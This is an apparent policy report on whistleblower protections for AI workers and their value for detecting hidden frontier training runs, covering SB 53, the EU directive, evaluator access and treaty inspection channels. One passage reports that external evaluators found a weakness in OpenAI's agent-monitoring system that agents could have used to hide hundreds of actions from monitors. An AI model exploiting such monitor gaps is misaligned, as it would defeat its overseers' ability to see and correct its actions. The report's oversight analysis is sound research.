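California's transparency act, SB 53, gives its strongest protection for AI staff to a "covered employee", defined as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An engineer who keeps a training cluster running probably doesn't qualify, and neither does a contractor. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the group.

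A covered employee can report a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If the company punishes her, she only has to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Luskin (2025) criticizes the act overall in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credits it with protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff their rights.

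Other employees in California can rely on an older law that SB 53 leaves in force, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law, including SB 53, but not one who reports a danger that involves no such violation.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects many people besides current employees, including contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers, as Koivula and Koch explain in a guide to the directive. It also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without clearly breaking it, which could matter if a company arranged a training run specifically to avoid having to notify the Commission.

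New York's RAISE Act appears to contain no whistleblower section, so employees there would depend on section 740 of the state's Labor Law. That section covers breaches of law and substantial dangers to public health or safety. However, an employee must usually try to tell her employer before she goes to a public body, with exceptions such as when she has reason to expect that the company would destroy the evidence.

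The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would give AI workers a single federal whistleblower law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with bipartisan support. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so if this one doesn't pass by early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but it is unclear what form any AI legislation will take, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

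| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Breaches of the act; specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers with power to act | Court orders against retaliation; legal fees |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Any employee | Suspected breaches of state, federal or local rules | Government agencies, managers with power to act | Damages; a civil penalty |
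| EU Whistleblower Directive | Anyone with a work-related connection, including contractors and suppliers | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, now including the AI Act | The employer or the authorities; the public in some cases | Interim relief and compensation under national law |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Suspected breaches of law; substantial and specific danger to the public | Managers and public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay and damages |
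| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law; a poor response to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the federal bill but identify several gaps. An employee who reports a danger would be protected only if she could show that her company had failed "to appropriately respond" to it. No other federal whistleblower law has this condition, and a company could argue that almost any response was appropriate. The bill also doesn't cover reports of state law violations, even though the states have written most of the American rules on frontier AI.

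Double back pay might not make up for lost unvested shares. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year, holds $2 million in unvested shares, and wins her case two years after the company dismisses her. She would receive $1.6 million in double back pay, plus interest. Gitau and colleagues warn that the case law on unvested shares is unsettled, so she couldn't be sure of recovering the $2 million in shares.

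### Three invented employees

Maya is an engineer in San Francisco. Her company is training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and plans to tell nobody for a year. She thinks the public should know and considers calling a journalist.

None of these laws would protect Maya. SB 53 doesn't require companies to give notice of individual runs, so she has no violation to report under section 1102.5. Federal trade-secret law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of the law. If she calls the journalist, the company can fire her and probably sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

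Maya's position would change if the company had also violated its own published safety framework, which SB 53 requires a large developer to follow. If the company promised in that framework to run a particular safety test during training and then skipped it, she could report the omission to the attorney general under section 1102.5, and would naturally mention the training run. How much she can safely reveal therefore depends partly on what her employer has promised and how specifically.

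If Maya worked on catastrophic risks, she could also report a specific and substantial danger even if the company had broken no rule. But she would need evidence about what the model might do, and that evidence may not exist until late in training.

Tomas works in Munich for a company that sells its models across the EU. He has received an email telling six managers and engineers not to tell the Commission about a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the company should already have reported.

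Tomas has the best protection of the three. He can send the email to the AI Office anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* and answer the office's questions in a secure inbox. His employer may still guess who reported it, because only six people received the email. The directive protects him from retaliation even if his name comes out. If he is wrong, perhaps because the company's lawyers had notified the Commission after all, he keeps that protection as long as he had reasonable grounds for his belief.

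The AI Office should tell Tomas what it has done within three months, or within six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It can act sooner, but a 96-day run could be nearly over by the three-month deadline. He may also go to the press in some circumstances, such as when there is an urgent danger to the public or he risks retaliation if he reports to the authorities.

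Suppose Tomas did the same job in San Francisco under a Californian contract. He could still use the Commission's tool, which is open to anyone with a professional connection to the company. But the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders, says the directive's protection against retaliation applies to people whose contracts are under EU law. Section 1102.5 wouldn't clearly help either, because it concerns breaches of American rules. Nor would the proposed federal act, unless he could also show a breach of federal law or a substantial danger. AIWI says some American employees may qualify for protection from the US Securities and Exchange Commission through a separate procedure. Without legal protection, he would have to rely on the AI Office to keep his name secret.

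This gap matters because many of the engineers who would see a company breach the European duty to notify work in California.

Ruth is a hypothetical contractor who maintains the chips for a classified American training run. The government has made the run lawful and is hiding it to mislead its rivals. SB 53 excludes contractors from its special protection, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

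Gitau and colleagues describe a separate federal law that protects contractors' employees who report wrongdoing on government work, though the intelligence agencies have their own rules. Ruth could take a complaint to an inspector general (an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency) or, through approved routes, to a congressional committee. These officials could act on fraud or danger to the public, but they would have little reason to act on a complaint that the run was secret, because it was meant to be.

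The proposed federal act would cover Ruth as a contractor, but it protects only "lawful" disclosures, so it wouldn't protect her if she gave classified information to a newspaper. A European contractor in her position would be no better protected, because the AI Act exempts systems built solely for military or national security purposes and the directive leaves the rules on classified information in place. Ruth also has no international inspector to turn to, and she could go to prison if she told a rival government.

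### What companies promise their staff

Maya's options depend mainly on her company because the law gives her none. In July 2024, two months after the dispute over Kokotajlo's shares became public, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality terms appeared to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to stop such disclosures. In October, it became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy.

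Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises OpenAI's policy as too general, with few specific guarantees for people who use it. Reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also have to defend the company in any resulting dispute. Most of OpenAI's American staff have no fixed contract and could lose large future payouts if the company dismissed them.

Anthropic's record is mixed too. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained terms against disparaging the company, and promised not to enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. That October, in the Responsible Scaling Policy setting out its safety commitments, it promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. Transformer reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish a full whistleblowing policy, which would make it the second major AI company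 to do so. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, welcomed the decision because no scandal had forced it. He wanted to see whether Anthropic would also publish how many reports it received and what happened to them, which OpenAI had not committed to do.

Anthropic has been less consistent in its support for legal protection. It eventually backed SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, but criticised its whistleblower section. It supported SB 53, which defines employees more narrowly and sets a higher threshold for what they may report. Its own draft federal law would require developers to protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), but would override some state laws on disclosing risks. If it replaced parts of SB 53, it could remove some state rules whose breach Californian employees can now report.

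Koch told Transformer that one AI company, which he did not name, had sent his group a legal demand to stop campaigning for published whistleblowing policies. Even a good internal policy would do little to reveal a hidden run, because the managers who receive the report normally know about the run already and, if it is lawful, have no reason to tell anyone else.

Staff also judge a policy by what happens to colleagues who speak up. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that this discourages remaining staff from speaking up.

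### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An outside evaluator who works within a company could learn of a training run without any employee having to risk reporting it. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such embedded evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence.

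The negotiations that followed were less generous. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with them, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened in its talks with some evaluators. The companies described their terms to Reuters as follows:

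- Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms.
- OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It would remove confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The negotiators also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator from working at two companies at once. Both measures would protect trade secrets but make evaluators less useful for finding hidden runs. An engineer is unlikely to confide in an evaluator while a manager's representative is in the room, and an evaluator who knows only one company may find it harder to recognise an unusual use of chips.

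Evaluators may see information that they cannot publish, as a pilot at OpenAI shows. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and they used company devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

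METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no right to independently disclose those redactions. They said in October that they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

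If evaluators must keep redactions secret, readers of a report that mentions no hidden training run can't tell whether the evaluators found nothing or the company removed what they found. With the right to disclose redactions, evaluators can tell readers that the company removed a passage about computing, although the passage could have contained only an ordinary trade secret.

The same two groups had somewhat more freedom in their August report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI redacted private information, but METR and Redwood said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They also admitted that, in writing and editing the report, they had considered the risk that it would deter companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents. An evaluator who depends on a company for access has a reason to be tactful even without a restrictive contract.

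On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, for its first phase of embedded evaluations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of OpenAI's September pledge, which he understood as a promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

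To identify an unreported run, evaluators would need a list of the company's runs, a list of its notifications, and permission to tell a regulator if the two did not match. The terms Reuters described concern publication, not confidential reports to a regulator. If the contract allowed it, an evaluator could keep every trade secret out of a public report and still tell the Commission in confidence about a missing notification.

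The law protects evaluators who report concerns unevenly. The EU directive covers suppliers and contractors, so an evaluator working under an EU contract should qualify. Gitau and colleagues warn that the proposed American act probably wouldn't protect an evaluation organisation's staff against the AI company, because the AI company doesn't employ them. They suggest covering anyone a developer has given access to a private AI system under a written agreement.

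Anthropic's draft federal law would go further and require evaluators to report some dangers. They would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to tell the Department of Commerce about an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would not require evaluators to report a secret run if they found no such risk.

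### What outsiders know about China

Chinese law encourages people to report many kinds of wrongdoing. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for large rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations or major hidden dangers. The Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report conduct that endangers networks and requires the authorities to keep the person's identity confidential. Users can also complain to the authorities about services that break the 2023 rules on generative AI.

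It is much less clear whether these rules would help an engineer who knew about a hidden run. China's main rules on generative AI apply to services for the public, and no rule well known abroad requires companies to notify the government of each training run. A Chinese engineer in Maya's position would therefore probably have no breach to report. One in Ruth's position would face possible imprisonment under the state secrets law and, like Pasechnik, could report at home only to the government that had ordered the work.

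It is also hard to tell from written rules how officials treat the people who use them. There is no well-known case of a Chinese AI employee reporting a training run, so outsiders don't know whether officials would investigate, protect the employee or just inform the employer. Such reports may have been kept private or never made. Little is known about how often Californian employees use SB 53 either, but from January 2027 the state's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of their reports.

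## What protected reporting channels would add to detection

Laws that protect AI whistleblowers are too new for anyone to measure whether they would expose hidden training runs. Corporate fraud and unsafe workplaces are the closest subjects with good data. American courts and regulators have decades of records on who reported them and what happened next.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and discarded those that looked frivolous or involved smaller or foreign companies, which left 216. They then read roughly 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud.

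The companies themselves revealed about 30 per cent of the frauds. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17 per cent, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 per cent, journalists and industry regulators 13 per cent each, and auditors 10.5 per cent.

Rewards seem to make employees much more likely to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. These rewards are most often available in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds there, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Frivolous lawsuits were less common in health care, so the rewards do not appear to have led to many false accusations.

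Dyck and colleagues found no sign that legal protection had the same effect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud, but the share of cases that employees exposed fell from 18 to 13 per cent afterwards. The sample covers only about two years under the new law, so this is weak evidence that protection fails. Employees might understandably distrust the law, since 82 per cent of the whistleblowers whose names became known said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

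That last figure comes from only 17 people. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits. It compared parts of the United States where three appeals-court decisions had increased whistleblowers' likely rewards with parts where they had not. Courts in the affected areas received 6.9 per cent more lawsuits. The government investigated the average case for 36.5 per cent longer, and slightly more cases ended in a settlement, which suggests that the extra reports were useful.

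Dey and colleagues also tracked as many as 1,168 whistleblowers. Only 21 per cent of the employees reported no retaliation, and more than a third said their employer had fired them. The whistleblowers' income was about $6,500 a year lower than that of similar colleagues, while the expected reward was about $140,000. However, the researchers estimated income from people's neighbourhoods, which is a crude measure of individual earnings.

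Workers also report more when retaliation would cost them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Workers then filed more safety complaints, and inspectors found more violations. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely. This evidence for protection is stronger than the evidence against it from the Sarbanes-Oxley comparison, although unemployment benefits may reassure people more than a right to sue.

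Employees also need to know that a channel exists. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025), a preliminary draft, examined 554 press releases in which the American workplace safety agency named companies that had broken its rules. After a release, tips from nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15 per cent, returning to normal after about six months. The rise was concentrated in states with strong unions and in cases the news media covered. The paper also cites an earlier survey in which 59 per cent of employees thought their identity would come out even if they reported anonymously.

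A channel can prevent wrongdoing without receiving any reports. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced rewards for people who report securities violations. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies whose staff could already earn them under state laws. Accounting fraud became 12 to 22 per cent less likely in the newly exposed group. The effect might be larger for unreported training runs, because notifying the regulator removes the risk of being reported and costs a company far less than giving up the profits of a fraud.

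### How far a hidden run resembles fraud

Employees learn about both fraud and hidden training runs through their ordinary work, while outsiders have to search for them. But fraud also leaves false accounts for auditors to find, and short sellers can profit from exposing it. Hidden runs give outsiders much less evidence and incentive, so there would probably be fewer discoveries than with fraud, and employees would make a larger share of them.

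The False Claims Act's rewards are harder to copy. A hidden training run takes no money from the government, so there is none to recover and share with the informant. A regulator could instead pay the informant from a fine. At the False Claims Act's rates, she would receive between €2.25 million and €4.5 million from a €15 million fine under the EU's AI Act. That could compensate an engineer who lost $2 million in unvested shares, but the average False Claims Act reward would cover only 7 per cent of her loss. The EU's whistleblower directive also does not require governments to offer rewards.

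Fraud is also illegal by definition, but staff on a training run often can't tell whether it breaks a rule. All these studies come from a country whose government wanted the information. They are a reasonable guide to unreported runs but provide almost no evidence about what staff would do if their own government were hiding the run.

There is little systematic evidence about AI workers. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former staff of frontier developers. Many interviewees did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A campaign group conducted these interviews, so they show that distrust exists but not how common it is.

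Working with Coventry University, AIWI has also designed an anonymous survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers what they know about disclosure channels and what stops them from speaking up. Participation is voluntary, so employees with a grievance may be overrepresented. Those who fear their employer may not take part, which would bias the results in the other direction.

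### What a channel could change

The simple leak formula shows how much a good channel might achieve. If 300 people know about a hidden run and each has a 0.01 per cent chance per year of exposing it, the chance of exposure within a year is about 3 per cent. If a protected channel raised each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance of exposure would be about 26 per cent. Both per-person chances are invented. The lower one is within the range Grimes estimated from the three scandals he studied, and the higher one is about four times his maximum.

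None of the studies found a tenfold increase. The table applies their results to the same 300 people, starting from the invented 0.01 per cent. The health-care figure assumes that people other than employees exposed fraud at the same rate in health care as elsewhere. Employees exposed 41 frauds for every 59 exposed by others in health care, compared with 14 for every 86 elsewhere. On that assumption, health-care employees exposed fraud at about 4.3 times the rate of employees elsewhere.

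| Change in each insider's chance of speaking | Where the change comes from | Chance of exposure in one year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Invented starting point | 3.0% |
| 6.9% higher | Larger rewards (Dey and colleagues) | 3.2% |
| 15% higher | Publicity about enforcement (Heese and Leonelli) | 3.4% |
| 4.3 times higher | Health care compared with other industries (Dyck and colleagues) | 12% |
| 10 times higher | Invented | 26% |

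The smaller increases come from improvements to existing programmes, so they may understate the effect of creating a channel where there was none. The health-care comparison is closer to that situation, but it rests on few cases, and the industries differ in other ways. A tenfold increase is therefore an optimistic assumption rather than a forecast.

Even with a tenfold increase, exposure would often come too late to stop a run. Over the 96 days that 30,000 H100s need for 10²⁶ FLOP, the chance of exposure would be only about 8 per cent. If the same 300 people had also known about the plan for six months beforehand, it would be about 20 per cent. A channel can reduce the delay by letting people speak earlier. Someone who has to find a lawyer, or wait for a trip abroad as Pasechnik did, may lose months or years after deciding to talk.

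A channel can also help a regulator check a rumour. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a company has an unreported run, then hears a rumour that is twice as likely if the run exists. The probability rises to only 4 per cent. But if the rumour came from an insider and she uses the channel, the regulator can ask her which building the chips are in and when the run began. Suppose electricity records then show that the building's power use jumped that same week. If such a match is 20 times as likely when her account is true as when it is false, the probability rises to 45 per cent, which is a good reason to demand documents.

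Protected reporting works best where the authority has a list of notified runs to compare with the report. The European Commission has such a list, but California's attorney general does not.

### A channel that inspectors could run under a treaty

Baker and colleagues designed a whistleblower programme for a harder case, in which a state is determined to hide a violation. Encrypted messages would not protect an engineer if the state had cameras in her office or had tampered with her computer. They therefore propose that inspectors secure a building near the employer's offices and meet employees there in person. The state would have to send relevant staff regularly. All visits would last the same length of time, so that nobody outside could tell who had talked.

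An insider can normally keep the secret by doing nothing, but if inspectors visited regularly and met staff in private, she would have to lie or refuse to answer. Suppose 60 of the 300 insiders attended such meetings in the first three months, and each had a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing the run. The chance of at least one doing so would be 26 per cent, which the earlier example took a full year to reach. These inputs are invented too, and nobody has tried such meetings with AI staff.

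Inspectors could not meet everyone, since the chip manufacturer TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees. Baker and colleagues would therefore concentrate on the most relevant people. The state might leave some of them off the list or send impostors. Inspectors could check the list against publication records and social media, and ask the people they meet questions that someone in that job should be able to answer. Old papers would be useful even if their authors had stopped publishing. For example, if a paper from three years ago names 12 specialists in large-scale training, inspectors could ask to meet them.

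Employees would also see parts of what their employer had declared to the inspectors. In one version, the employer loads a personal computer with its training code and a record of how it divided its computing among projects. Each employee reads the parts related to her work while representatives of both sides watch the room but cannot see the screen. The inspectors take only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the files, to confirm that the employer has made the same declaration elsewhere.

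A technician could reveal a violation this way without realizing that one had occurred. Suppose she maintained 12,000 chips in March and the declaration lists 8,000 in her building. She can tell the inspectors that the number is wrong without knowing what the other 4,000 chips were doing.

Both sides would agree in advance on the questions inspectors may ask, to limit what employees reveal. An employee could describe a violation and say where to look for evidence, but could hand over digital copies of models, data or code only through a system designed to keep them confidential. If an inspector pressed her for trade secrets, she could tell her employer. Informants could earn rewards, perhaps only after inspectors had independently confirmed their reports, which would reduce the temptation to invent a violation.

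An informant might also need to leave the country. Baker and colleagues list asylum among the possible incentives, and Scher and Thiergart propose that governments guarantee it. The MIRI draft treaty also includes whistleblower provisions, which would matter more there than in a treaty that limits only training runs, because the draft would also ban some research. A researcher could report an order to develop a forbidden training method long before her employer had assembled enough chips to use it.

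AI systems that replace some of the staff could also report violations. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require developers to train such systems to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A developer could train this behaviour out of its systems or never include it, but the people who arranged that would know about the breach and could report it.

### Loyal staff, families and false reports

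A state could assign a covert run mainly to people it had vetted for loyalty. If 280 of the 300 insiders would never talk, and the other 20 each had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of doing so, the chance of exposure within a year would fall from 26 to 2 per cent. Vetting takes time and excludes some skilled people, so it could slow the project down. But Baker and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether rewards and protection could overcome a major effort to secure loyalty.

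Compartmentalising staff is a weaker defence against a channel that lets people check declarations, as the example of the technician and the 12,000 chips shows. However, such a channel only works at declared sites. People at a hidden data centre have no declaration to check and would not be on the list of visitors. Inspectors would have to notice that these people were missing, and might not if the state had hired graduates who had never published.

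Retaliation against families is harder to prevent. An engineer who receives asylum may leave behind parents, a partner or children whom her government can punish. A guarantee of asylum could cover close relatives, but they would still have to get out, and several members of one family leaving at once would reveal who had talked. Anonymity is therefore worth more than asylum to most informants. It is least reliable when few people know a secret, because officials who learn that inspectors have a detail can narrow the suspects to those few. Inspectors could wait to act until they had found the same fact through another source, but the training run would continue in the meantime.

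False reports are easier for a domestic regulator to manage. Suppose 50 companies each have 300 employees who know about large runs, and one in 1,000 of them files a mistaken or malicious report each year. The regulator would receive 15 false reports a year. If one company had an unreported run and its staff were as willing to talk as in the optimistic example, the regulator could also expect 0.3 true reports a year. About one report in 50 would be true, but officials with a list of notified runs could probably resolve most of the false ones quickly.

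In an earlier paper, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that only 30 per cent of the False Claims Act lawsuits they studied ended in a settlement, which raised the concern that rewards attract meritless claims. But a true allegation can still fail for lack of proof. They later found that larger rewards slightly increased the share of lawsuits that settled, which also counts against the idea that money mainly attracts meritless claims.

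False reports would do more harm under a treaty. An inspection of a military site could cause a diplomatic crisis, and a rival could plant false informants to get inspectors into secret buildings or to discredit the channel. Asylum would also give people who want to emigrate a reason to invent a violation. Granting asylum only after a report is confirmed would discourage this, but it would leave honest informants exposed while they wait.

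Executives fear that staff would give away trade secrets while claiming to report wrongdoing, and Transformer describes this fear as legitimate. But a useful report about a hidden run can leave out most of what a competitor would want. An authority can start checking without the model's design or training data if it has the date, the building and the number of chips. Those three details still have commercial value, so the authority would have to keep them confidential. If the run turned out to be lawful but unannounced, officials could close the case without making the run public.

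### Rotblat's wider circle of informants

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to building a bomb. He later helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament in private. In the 1950s, American disarmament researchers wrote about "inspection by the people". Rotblat later developed the idea under the name "societal verification", most fully in a 1993 essay on how to police a world without nuclear weapons.

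Joseph Rotblat wanted a disarmament treaty to require every country to pass a law making it a right and a duty to report violations to an international authority. Any citizen could do so, but he expected scientists and engineers to be especially useful because they would understand what they saw. In his 1995 Nobel Peace Prize lecture, he argued that whistleblowing should become part of the scientist's ethos and called for Mordechai Vanunu's release.

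Unlike a channel for employees, Rotblat's proposal includes people who have no connection with the secret project. A legal duty to report would also give informants a defence against a charge of treason, at least on paper. But a government willing to break the treaty could ignore that law too, and punish the informant for some other offence.

Applied to AI, his idea would include suppliers and colleagues from other organisations. Baker and colleagues point out that people who supply chips and energy, build data centres, or handle purchasing and legal work would also know something about an undeclared site. The table compares what different people could report and how an innocent explanation might mislead them.

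| Informant | What the informant could know | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer on the run | That it exists, and its approximate size | The company has already notified the authority |
| Data-centre technician | The place and the number of chips | The chips are serving customers |
| Chip or electricity supplier | The place, delivery dates and power use | A known data centre is expanding |
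| Finance or legal employee | The cost, and perhaps whether the company notified anyone | The budget covers several smaller runs |
| Conference colleague | Who has disappeared from view, and perhaps where they went | A new job at a secretive company |

Reports from suppliers would add the most to detection. Suppliers know where equipment went, a state may have vetted them less carefully than it vetted its engineers, and their evidence includes invoices and meter readings that inspectors can verify. They usually would not know whether the chips were training a model, so their reports would be most useful under a treaty that required states to declare every large data centre. An undeclared building would then be a violation regardless of how its chips were used.

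A conference colleague would rarely have proof of an undisclosed training run, but might report that a friend who used to discuss her work now changes the subject, or that someone asked for advice on a fault that occurs only in very large clusters. One such report should hardly change an authority's estimate, but several reports from people who had not spoken to each other could help inspectors decide whom to interview.

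Small specialties are the most promising place to look for such informants. An academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 researchers in hardware security, including students, and that the few groups best at attacking hardware know each other. A state that wanted to defeat monitoring devices inside AI chips might need people with these skills. Inspectors could plausibly offer each of these researchers a private meeting and ask what they were working on and which colleagues had stopped answering messages.

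Opening the channel this widely could noticeably improve detection if outsiders used it. If the 300 insiders each had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of exposing the run, the chance of exposure within a year would be 26 per cent. Adding 2,000 suppliers and former colleagues, each with a 0.01 per cent chance per year of providing a lead that exposed the run, would raise it to 39 per cent. But thousands of others who knew nothing about a hidden run could also report suspicions, and the authority would need enough investigators to find the few useful leads.
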